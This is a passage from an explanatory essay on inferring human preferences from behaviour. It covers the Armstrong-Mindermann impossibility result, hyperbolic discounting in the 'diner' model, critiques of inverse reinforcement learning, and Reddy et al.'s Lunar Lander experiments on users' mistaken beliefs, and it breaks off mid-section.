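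This result bounds the worst case but does not show that the worst case is likely. A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem, and advised more emphasis on the part about simplicity. Another said that existing IRL methods work well enough in practice without any guarantee of recovering the true reward.

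### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

*No-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no method succeeds without assumptions, are common in computer science and rarely prevent practical work. For example, infinitely many rules fit every sunrise so far but disagree about tomorrow's, yet people still predict it. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remedy fails when inferring preferences.

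They measure the complexity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy from it with one short instruction, "apply p to R", so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build the degenerate pairs from it with a few more lines of code. For instance, R_π needs only a check of whether an action matches π. For some small constant c, this gives

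$$K(\text{any pair that fits}) \ge K(\pi) - c, \qquad K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c.$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. This assumes a programming language in which the extra lines are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0", but they would have to know the true pair first. The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the theorem's novelty also wanted an upper limit on the constants, because a large constant would let a huge number of pairs count as "among the simplest".

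Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs. Suppose each sign adds one bit to the program and each bit halves the prior probability. The observer then favours the version without minus signs by 4 to 1, giving it a probability of 80%. Both versions fit everything he will ever see, so further observation will not change that probability. It is also not obvious which version should carry the signs, because a programmer who works with losses instead of rewards would put them on the other one.

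Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that counts running time does not necessarily penalise the greedy pair. The pair would normally have to run the policy once for every possible action, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code avoids the extra work. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's post in a series on value learning, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and takes it as only suggestive about the simplicity penalties that machine learning uses in practice.

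### The protester as a double negative

An anti-greedy machine may seem far-fetched, but the mistaken protester is one in a small way. She behaves exactly like the saboteur, and a line of algebra shows why. If e(a) is the true effect of action a on support for the ban, the weights that the two give to each action are

$$\underbrace{\exp\big(\beta \cdot (-1) \cdot e(a)\big)}_{\text{saboteur}} = \underbrace{\exp\big(\beta \cdot (+1) \cdot (-e(a))\big)}_{\text{mistaken protester}}.$$

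If R is support for the ban and p is the planner of someone who knows the effects, the saboteur is (p, −R) and the protester is (−p, R). Changing both signs turns one pair into the other and leaves the actions the same, so a year of blockades could not change the observer's initial odds.

In the last section, the observer used her vote for the ban to infer what she wants. But she might also be wrong about what her vote does. Suppose she blocks roads and votes in favour. Either she wants the ban and is wrong about what blockades achieve, or she opposes it, is right about blockades, and thinks a vote in favour counts against it. These descriptions are again (p, R) and (−p, −R). The observer rejects the second because hardly anybody votes the wrong way by accident. He is surely right, but he could not have learned that from her behaviour.

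### Is the true pair the simplest after all?

The degenerate pairs are most harmful if they are simpler than the true pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are. They argue mainly that a sensible account of a person contains a lot of detail about her biases. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, an effect known as *anchoring*. A full account would have to explain why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple formula.

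Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that these arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might be the person's real planner applied to her real reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to contain that program and add something to it. Kokotajlo claimed only that the paper had not ruled this out.

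He also thought the argument proved too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, and that split also has degenerate versions, such as a universe that started as an empty void under a law listing everything that will ever happen. Physicists have also searched for the laws for a long time without finishing. He argued that if this doesn't make Occam's razor useless in physics, it doesn't make it useless for inferring preferences.

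Armstrong answered that physicists mainly try to predict events, which corresponds to learning the policy. With unlimited data and computing power, he argued, a physicist would be finished, but someone looking for preferences would still have to divide the policy in two. Kokotajlo objected that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and must separate laws from conditions to find out. Armstrong granted that two bits of information would exclude the degenerate pairs, but he expected slightly less degenerate pairs to take their place. He thought that anyone who excluded them all would in effect have specified the right answer by hand.

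Armstrong and Kokotajlo spent longest on the biases. A true pair determines both what a person does and how far each action falls short of what she wants. Armstrong argued that a program that yields both must be longer than one that yields only her actions, unless the biases follow from the actions in some simple way. Kokotajlo said that this assumed what Armstrong needed to prove. Armstrong eventually agreed that such a way might exist, but said that somebody would have to show it and that the failure to find one so far was evidence against it.

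Kokotajlo has the stronger argument on this part, since the conjecture is still unproven. He is less convincing about the minus signs. He argued that if Occam's razor can't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), it can't separate any theory from a copy with two cancelling inversions. That hardly matters in physics, because the copy makes the same predictions. But an assistant that infers preferences takes R out of the pair and pursues it with a better planner of its own, so it would pursue opposite goals depending on which pair it inferred.

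Simplicity may even favour a cynical explanation of why people set back their own goals. Kokotajlo imagines someone who says he cares about the poor but gives little, and gives it showily and to ineffective charities. Supposing that he wants to look caring is simpler than adding a separate excuse for each failing, and Kokotajlo was inclined to think the simpler explanation might well be right. By the same reasoning, a protester who blocks roads year after year wants attention, or wants the campaign to fail. But the activists in the pilot study who favoured extreme protest apparently believed it would win people over.

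### Whether there is a fact to find

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* takes up a different objection, from a commenter called Veedrac. Armstrong and Mindermann compare mathematical descriptions of a person, but two descriptions can be equally simple when the things they describe are not. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither version is simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac thought suffering and happiness were like this, so someone who skilfully seeks happiness would differ physically from someone who seeks misery and keeps failing.

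Armstrong thinks a preference is an interpretation that people place on an agent. People interpret each other in similar ways because evolution gave them similar capacities for empathy, and this makes the interpretation feel like a fact. An AI without those capacities could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says "It would not be wrong." The exchange ended when Veedrac asked whether he would say the same of an observer that understood exactly what it is like to be a person.

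The disagreement matters more for the protester than for the button machine, which presumably feels nothing. If Veedrac is right, there is a fact about whether she would be glad to see the ban pass, but an observer who sees only her actions cannot learn it without knowing how her feelings affect them.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and they mostly agree with one another. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation. *Normative assumptions*, one of two posts with that title, defines a normative assumption as one that favours one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is an example, because it rules out the anti-rational planner by assumption.

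Shared judgements of error are another source. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, and hardly anyone thinks people actually want to pay prices close to a number they have just heard. The other *Normative assumptions* post describes variations on the experiment. In one, the seller insults or compliments the customer, who offers less or more accordingly. In another, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. The offer might change by the same amount each time, but the post calls the response to a random number a bias and the response to a public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. These verdicts differ because of an opinion about what people may reasonably care about. A commenter pointed out that someone could in principle enjoy being anchored and willingly pay for it.

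Feelings of regret seem to be better evidence of what a person wants. Suppose a man receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the phone. If the observer assumes that such statements are accurate, they can conclude that he prefers the sword. But he could still be anti-rational. He may want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that he tells the truth.

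The observer can do better if he also sees the man try to get the sword. To keep believing the man is anti-rational, the observer now has to suppose a planner that works properly for getting presents and backwards for talking about them. Such planners are more complicated, so Occam's razor now counts against them. But people are also polite, so "I'm happy with it" is weak evidence if the present came from a beloved aunt. Listing the situations in which to believe people would bring back much of the complexity.

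### How weak the assumptions can be

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this should be easy. He gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. If we accept this as evidence of what he wanted, we can rule out the reward function under which he wanted to be stabbed, along with a great many others. Armstrong agreed that a few such constraints rule out the pairs in his post, but thought that many wrong pairs would remain, some simpler than the right one. The two never settled how many constraints would be enough.

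One natural assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. On the button machine, random pressing would average 5 points in ten turns under either R(0) or R(1). In the run described above, the machine scored 6 under R(0) and 4 under R(1), so the assumption favours R(0). But if the outsider had pressed X after the third turn instead of the sixth, the scores would have been 3 and 7, and the assumption would have favoured R(1). The machine's program is the same in both runs, so the result depends on when the outsider pressed X. R(2) always passes because it rewards whatever the machine does.

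The mistaken protester fails this test. With the effects from the last section, choosing between blockades and lobbying by coin toss would lower support for the ban by half a point on average, whereas her own choices lower it by about 1.9 points. An observer who assumes that people beat chance would have to conclude that she doesn't want the ban. On a larger scale, another commenter pointed out that if people's actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would, an AI that relies on this assumption will infer that they want that future.

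Another approach is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and can lose only if her opponent, Bob, has four tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confident manner has persuaded her that he has the tens. She makes the same move either way, but her program would differ. In the first case, it would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they are good. In the second, it would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they are bad. Anyone who could read the program could tell which motive she had, provided that its variables stand for what their names suggest.

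*Normative assumptions need not be complex* turns this into a rule. The rule searches the agent's program for a part that scores histories and a part that chooses actions by those scores. If it finds both, it takes the scores as the reward function. Although the rule is short, it can pick out reward functions far more complicated than itself. On Armstrong's machine it would find no such parts and return zero, which agrees with the reader who compared the machine to a pen. But Armstrong concedes that it would also return zero on a human brain. Nobody has written a version designed for people, but he thinks one could still be simpler than the preferences it extracts.

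Weak assumptions are therefore enough only to rule out the absurd pairs. These assumptions amount to a couple of bits of information, and any sane observer would readily make them. Deciding whether a particular woman on a particular road is mistaken, expressive or insincere takes much stronger assumptions, and people with different views of protest are likely to make different ones.

### Responses from 2025 and 2026

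Recent work has mostly accepted the result and looked for defensible assumptions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) restates the difficulty for a system with an archive of observations of any length. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive but have different best actions. The system's chances of picking the right action in each world add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Learning someone's preferences may still be possible, because the proof applies only when the two archives are indistinguishable. A system that can ask a question may get an answer that distinguishes the two worlds.

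Another option is to assume that people learn to choose well, not that they already do. A reader of Armstrong's original post proposed this with the example of a toddler who is offered a cupcake and a cricket each day. On the first day the child eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth day the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, and this change is better evidence of what the child wants than any single choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines a formal version that assumes only that the agent's average loss from its mistakes shrinks towards zero. An observer of such an agent can in general recover the preferred action in each state, but nothing about how the other actions rank. Learning more requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality.

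This would help with the commuter, who discovers her mistake when she reaches the office. It would help less with the protester, because she never sees what public support would have been without her blockade and may repeat her mistake for years.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the planner from data. It argues that methods which use behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. It proposes learning that connection from cases where the reward is already known, then applying it where the reward is unknown. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases in related ways, and a later section describes their results. This approach still needs the normative assumption, because somebody has to vouch that the known rewards are correct and that people make the same kinds of error in the new cases. For road blockades, researchers would first have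 to find campaigns in which nobody doubts what the activists wanted.

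## A diner who means to eat well and ends up at the doughnut shop

Someone who sets out for a healthy meal and ends up eating a doughnut knows at once that her plan has failed, whereas the protester may never find out what her blockades did to public support. The diner may have had every fact right, but like the commuter who stays in bed, she suffers from weakness of will. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people like her. An agent walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, and an observer tries to infer what the agent wants from the route it takes.

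### How a preference reverses on the way

Most IRL methods assume *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for every step of delay. Evans and colleagues used *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists and economists often find a better match for people:

$$\text{discounted value} = \frac{\text{value}}{1 + k \times \text{delay}}.$$

A larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, a healthy meal is worth 10, and the café is one step beyond the doughnut shop.

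| Steps from the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Healthy meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

The diner prefers the meal until she reaches the door of the doughnut shop. When she is at the door, the extra step to the café halves the value of the meal, but when she is three steps from it, the extra step reduces that value by only a fifth.

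Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because the extra step always multiplies the meal's value by the same γ. If 10γ is more than 6 when she sets out, it is still more than 6 at the door. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1955 proof that exponential discounting is the only kind with this consistency. People in experiments do reverse their choices. For example, a hyperbolic discounter may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then take the $100 on day 30.

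### Naive and sophisticated diners

A *naive* diner assumes she will keep valuing things as she does now. She plans to eat at the café and takes the shortest route, which passes the doughnut shop. When she reaches the doughnut shop, she goes in instead of continuing to the café.

A *sophisticated* diner foresees that the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth 1.5 from where she stands. If a detour avoids the shop and adds one step, the meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so she takes the detour. If it adds two steps, the meal is worth about 1.4, so she goes for the doughnut on purpose.

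In the formal model, the two diners differ in one place. The expected utility of action a in state s, seen from a delay of d steps, is

$$\text{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where U is the utility without discounting, s′ is the next state and a′ is what she expects to do there. The naive diner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if she would still be looking at the doughnut from a distance. The sophisticated diner uses a delay of 0, which is how both of them will see the choice when they get there. Both choose with Boltzmann noise.

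An observer can infer different things from their routes. The naive diner passes the nearer doughnut branch and then stops at the farther one on her way to the café. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if the doughnuts had not tempted her, she would have kept walking. In the example above, ignoring noise and the nearer branch, the meal must be worth more than 7.5 to her, because she set out for the café, and less than 12, because she stopped. The sophisticated diner takes a one-step detour, so the meal must be worth between 9 and 12 to her. If it were worth more than 12, she could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in.

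If there is no detour, a sophisticated diner may go straight to the nearest doughnut shop. She then behaves just like someone who prefers doughnuts, so an observer can't tell from her route that she wants to eat well.

### Inferring preferences, discounting and beliefs together

Evans and colleagues' observer uses Bayes' rule to infer several things about the diner at once: how much she values each restaurant, her beliefs about which are open, her discount rate k, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. He starts by treating every value in a limited range as equally likely. The researchers wrote each kind of diner as a short program so that a computer could run through the combinations and score how well each explains the route.

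If we know the diner's beliefs are accurate, she took the naive route either because her choices are very noisy or because she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts.

The diner may also have acted on a false belief. Suppose the noodle shop, which lies along the sophisticated diner's detour, is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and gone to the café only after finding the shop shut. A strong liking for noodles best explains her route if she was confident that the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

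The researchers also tried a case with three outings, in which the diner eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. Under a model with only random error, the best explanation is that she prefers doughnuts and the café trip is noise. In the simplest Boltzmann version, with β at 1, the best fit gives doughnuts a utility about 0.7 higher than the café meal. The full model instead gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because a person who liked doughnuts best would have had little reason to take the detour. That probability was higher when the researchers assumed beforehand that very noisy choices were less likely.

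### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues then gave similar evidence to people, in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw the diner take either the naive or the sophisticated route, after two earlier outings on which she had gone to the café. The researchers told them that she knew the town and asked them to rate four explanations from 1 to 3. For both routes, people rated temptation, which she had either given in to or avoided, above a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a preference for doughnuts.

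In the second experiment, people saw a single route without the earlier outings and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the naive route and 40 explained the sophisticated one. The diner might now be wrong about which shops were open, and one doughnut branch might be better than the other. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for people and the model, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences for both. It ranked lower in the model because it explains these routes only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, like the 7.5 to 12 above.

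In the third, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54% judged that the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The reported margin is 7 points, so the true share could be slightly under half. Even so, people did not just count visits, since the diner had chosen doughnuts twice as often as the café.

These results show that people readily attribute behaviour to temptation and false belief, but those explanations can't be checked for correctness because the diner is invented and has no real preference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a standard other than human judgement.

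### Good predictions from the wrong preference

In a later critique of IRL, Owain Evans and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt point out that an observer can check his predictions of what people do but never sees their values directly. If his model of a person is wrong, he may therefore predict her actions well and still be wrong about what she wants.

Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands her goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make him less accurate than the first observer. If a shortcut to the goal appears, though, the first observer will wrongly expect her to ignore it.

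Steinhardt and Evans warn that the correct explanation may not predict behavior best, even with detailed data. They think it is reasonable to expect that it would, because people who study for an exam do it differently from people who read for fun, but a similar expectation has failed in language modeling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

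The available records make long-term plans harder to see. Companies mostly have short records of many people, and even a long record of one person usually covers only what she did online. It might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passed or the job it got her. Rohin Shah, who republished both this critique and Armstrong's post, notes that short records would not be a problem for an observer who knew the person's complete policy, as the observer of the button machine did.

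Unmodelled biases also end up in the inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Hyperbolic discounting could cause this. Suppose the work itself has a utility of −1, the reward has a utility of 6 and arrives four days after she does the work, and k is 1. She then values working today at −1 + 6/5 = 0.2 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 6/6 = 0.5, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she can only choose between 0.2 and nothing, so she does the work.

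Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on a case in which someone puts off a task and finishes it on day nine. After six days of waiting, the model that allowed only random error assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finished, it attributed her whole record to random error, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting value. The model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

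Allowing for the bias does not always recover the preference. In slides on their paper, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's draft and then puts it off for a week. Each day of delay does her a little harm, so she ends up worse off than if she had never promised. Both models inferred that she placed little value on helping her friend, although the estimate was somewhat higher in the model with discounting.

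The same slides describe a hiker who climbs a spectacular peak despite a small risk of disaster. Suppose the risk is 1% and a disaster would lower his utility by 10,000. If he weighed the risk properly, the view must be worth at least 100 more to him than the view from a safer peak. But if he decides by imagining ten ways the day could go, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes a disaster, and he might make the climb for a view that is only slightly better.

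Hyperbolic discounting may also be a wrong explanation of this kind. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern when people valued payments that involved similar calculations but no delay. They suggest that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculations. In an earlier version, Enke reported that ignoring this difficulty severely inflates estimates of how strongly people favour the present. *Variable time preference* proposes another explanation, that people discount exponentially but at a rate that varies from one choice to the next. An observer who fits k to a diner's choices may therefore be measuring her difficulty with the calculation or changes in her discount rate.

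### Which self has the true preference?

Evans and colleagues treat the utilities before discounting as the diner's real preferences, so the meal is worth 10 to her and the doughnut 6. But someone could object that she prefers the doughnut when she has to choose, and that her earlier plan was the mistake. The economics lecture *Procrastination Talk* (2014) makes the general point that procrastination and a bias toward the present are biases only relative to the standard model of rational choice. Favoring the diner's plan over her later choice is therefore a normative assumption.

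Skalse and Abate use a gym membership to show the difficulty. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after exercising. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated one doesn't buy it. A *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan whatever she feels later, buys it and exercises. Skalse and Abate say no policy here is unambiguously the best.

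More data would not settle the question either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations. Most people would still say that he may not value it, and that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. People base this judgement on what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think that knowledge would be hard to write into a model.

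One answer is to look at how people try to control themselves. Economists often treat demand for commitment, such as locking savings away, as evidence that people foresee their own temptation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) uses this to separate temptation from uncertainty, since people who fear temptation want to commit themselves, while people who are unsure about the future want to stay flexible. It also describes a standard test for temptation, which is to delay both options. If the diner orders today for next week and picks the healthy meal, the doughnut's appeal probably depends on its being in front of her.

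Her choice to commit is good evidence that she is tempted, but weaker evidence that the temptation is a mistake. She commits when she is three steps away, but at the door, where the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 5, she would give up as much as 1 to get out of the commitment. A naive diner would not ask for a commitment, because she doesn't expect to need one.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers another answer by distinguishing what people want from what they want to want. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire, and on Frankfurt's view her true self is the one that wants to paint. Brown grants that people partly create such desires, and that the lawyer's may have taken shape only when a colleague asked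 whether she always saw herself practising law. An observer who records her working days would learn nothing about her wish to paint.

Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal that relies on the choices people make after reflection. People who take longer over a decision, consult experts or try out the options may choose more in line with their values. An observer could in principle predict these choices, though Steinhardt and Evans say it is still hard to turn the idea into a safe and practical algorithm. The proposal also assumes that the reflective choice is the right one, and the diner might disagree when he is at the doughnut shop.

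Some researchers give weight to both the impulse and the deliberate goal. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as an impulsive system and a deliberate system with separate rewards, and treats behaviour as a weighted compromise between them. An observer who recovers both rewards still has to decide how much each should count. *Value learning for irrational toy models* considers agents made up of several parts with different preferences, and examines whether a learning method ranks one outcome above another when every part does.

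That test is useful because a helper can look for options that both of the diner's selves prefer, without having to decide which self is right. If someone brought the healthy meal to the door of the doughnut shop, the diner would value it at 10 and the doughnut at 6 when she got there. From three steps away, she would value them at 2.5 and 1.5.

### Work since 2025

The 2025 AAAI paper by Skalse and Abate shows that even when an observer knows exactly how someone discounts, more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the diner can stay at home or go into town, and k is 1. The observer can take any reward function that fits her behaviour, add 10 to every action available when she arrives in town, and subtract 5 from setting out. From home, the extra 10 is one step away and counts as 5, so the changes cancel. In town, every option has gone up by the same amount. The new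 reward function therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour.

But an adviser who gives later rewards their full weight would now rate going into town 5 points higher than before, and might tell her to go when he would otherwise have told her to stay home. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, unless the adviser discounts the next step exactly as she does. It therefore affects an adviser who wants to correct her impatience. Evans and colleagues limit the ambiguity by assuming that her utility comes from the restaurants, but the adviser can't confirm this from her route.

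Economists have made progress by making stronger assumptions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to recover a bias toward the present from observed choices if people are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee the bias. This helps with a diner who takes detours to avoid the doughnut shop, but it would misdescribe one who is surprised every time she buys a doughnut. Many researchers leave this bias out entirely, and Rawat and Rust describe both economists and IRL researchers as assuming that people maximise expected reward.

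In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies what happens when the observer acts on his inferences and the person knows it. A user wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer who distracts her. Her deliberate side decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive side decides for how long. If the singer holds her attention three times as long as calm music does, a platform maximising listening time will keep offering the singer unless she refuses the singer at least two times in three.

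Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only a user who looks far enough ahead will refuse. Shirali proves that users who plan over less than a critical horizon end up serving the platform's goal. Letting users signal their dislike through a small effort, such as an extra click, makes this horizon much shorter.

Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticizes several methods that model people's errors, including earlier work by Evans, for making this assumption. If a naive diner starts taking the detour after a month of eating doughnuts, an observer who assumes that her way of choosing never changes might attribute the detour to noise or a new preference for long walks.

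## A pilot who misjudges the controls

A driver who skids on an icy road chooses sensibly but is wrong about what the brakes will do, whereas the diner knows where every street leads and still ends up with a doughnut. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for cases like the driver's. The method first estimates what a person believes her actions will cause, then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants.

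They tested the method on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to try to land a small spacecraft between two flags. They assumed that players choose actions with Boltzmann noise, as in most IRL methods, but that players judge each action by the physics they imagine rather than the game's actual physics. A player who underestimates gravity, for example, fires the engine too late and crashes. An observer who assumes that the player understands gravity might conclude that the player wanted to crash.

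### Why one landing is not enough

Suppose a simpler lander has two buttons, L and R, which push it left and right, and there is a landing pad on each side. 95% of the time, the pilot presses the button he thinks is better. The observer doesn't know which pad the pilot wants, and thinks there is a 50% chance that he has the buttons reversed.

The pilot presses R. Either he wants the right-hand pad and knows what the buttons do, or he wants the left-hand pad and thinks the buttons are reversed. Both explanations fit equally well, as in the protester's case, so the observer still gives each pad a 50% probability, however often the pilot presses R.

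The observer then asks him to land on the left-hand pad, and he presses R again. He would do this 95% of the time if he had the buttons mixed up and 5% of the time if he didn't, so the observer becomes 95% sure that he has them mixed up. The observer is now also about 90% sure that the pilot wanted the left-hand pad on the first landing. If the pilot makes the same mistake on another landing with a known goal, that figure rises to about 95%. These figures assume that the pilot tries to land where the observer asks and that his beliefs about the buttons stay the same.

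An observer who doesn't know the goal has to rely on his prior probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. An observer who made that assumption about a pilot with reversed buttons would infer the wrong pad.

### How the algorithm works

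A mistaken pilot expects the craft to go somewhere other than where it goes, so the observer can't learn his beliefs just by recording its path. Reddy and colleagues use four steps to infer those beliefs from his choices.

1. They record a person doing several tasks with known rewards. In the lander game, these are landings at nine different sites.
2. They set up a separate function of action values, Qᵢ, for each task i, and a single internal model, T, for all the tasks. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person gives to ending up in state s′ after action a.
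3. They adjust the Qs and T together until the Qs predict the person's actions well and are also the values that someone who believed T would calculate.
4. They keep T and use it on tasks with unknown goals.

In the third step, a computer minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\,\text{observed}} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where πᵢ is the Boltzmann policy for Qᵢ. The first term is large when the person does things that the Qs make improbable. The second penalises any gap between the Qs and the internal model, with ρ setting how heavily a gap counts:

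$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

Here Vᵢ(s′) is the value of being in the next state. If the person thinks an action leads to a good state, the action must have a high value, and he should take it often.

A single known task may not be enough to determine what a pilot believes about the controls. If he only lands at one site, the algorithm can explain any button he presses by assuming he expects it to take him straight there. With several sites, it has to find one set of beliefs that explains his choices for all of them. The researchers also tried restricting which beliefs the algorithm could infer. One restriction assumes that a person may confuse the buttons but won't expect an effect that no button has. This helps when the assumption is roughly true, but the algorithm would misinterpret the beliefs of a pilot with some other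 misconception.

An assistant can use the fitted model to look up where a pilot expects a button to take him, then take the action that will come closest to that result, without needing to know his final goal. An observer can also use the model to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a new task, with the pilot's beliefs in place of the real physics.

### Simulated pilots and real ones

Reddy and colleagues began with simulated users, whose beliefs they could set and then compare with the algorithm's estimates. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares with four direction keys but had the keys mixed up, so that "left" might mean "down". The algorithm estimated these beliefs more accurately when it had more tasks to learn from, and learned them more easily when the user made the same mix-up everywhere than when it varied from square to square. Another user pushed an object towards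 a target as if it would stop whenever the user released the key. The object kept drifting, so it overshot the target or left the area. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user believed there was no inertia.

Standard IRL failed to learn the goals of a user with mixed-up keys, but succeeded once it had an estimate of what he believed the keys did. A rival method that learned beliefs and rewards together, with no known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers say their own algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

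Twelve people then played Lunar Lander for 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. The algorithm found that their unassisted play would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly, with weaker forces. With assistance based on this model, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

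The assistance clearly worked, but its success is weaker evidence that players had false beliefs about the physics. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A slower craft would also help someone who understood the physics but couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much calculation. The assistant can help in any of these cases, but explaining gravity would help only players who misunderstood it.

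Using known goals would be harder with the protester. Researchers could ask her to plan publicity for a new swimming pool and see whether she chose disruption, but she might reasonably think that a pool and an oil ban call for different tactics.

### Asking people what they expect

The simplest alternative is to ask the pilot. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argues that economists should do this routinely, because choices alone often can't show what people want. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

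Manski works out the best offers for six kinds of proposer, who differ in what they want and in what they expect the other player to accept. His fair-minded proposers care equally about both players' winnings. When the players have $12 to divide, the best offers are as follows.

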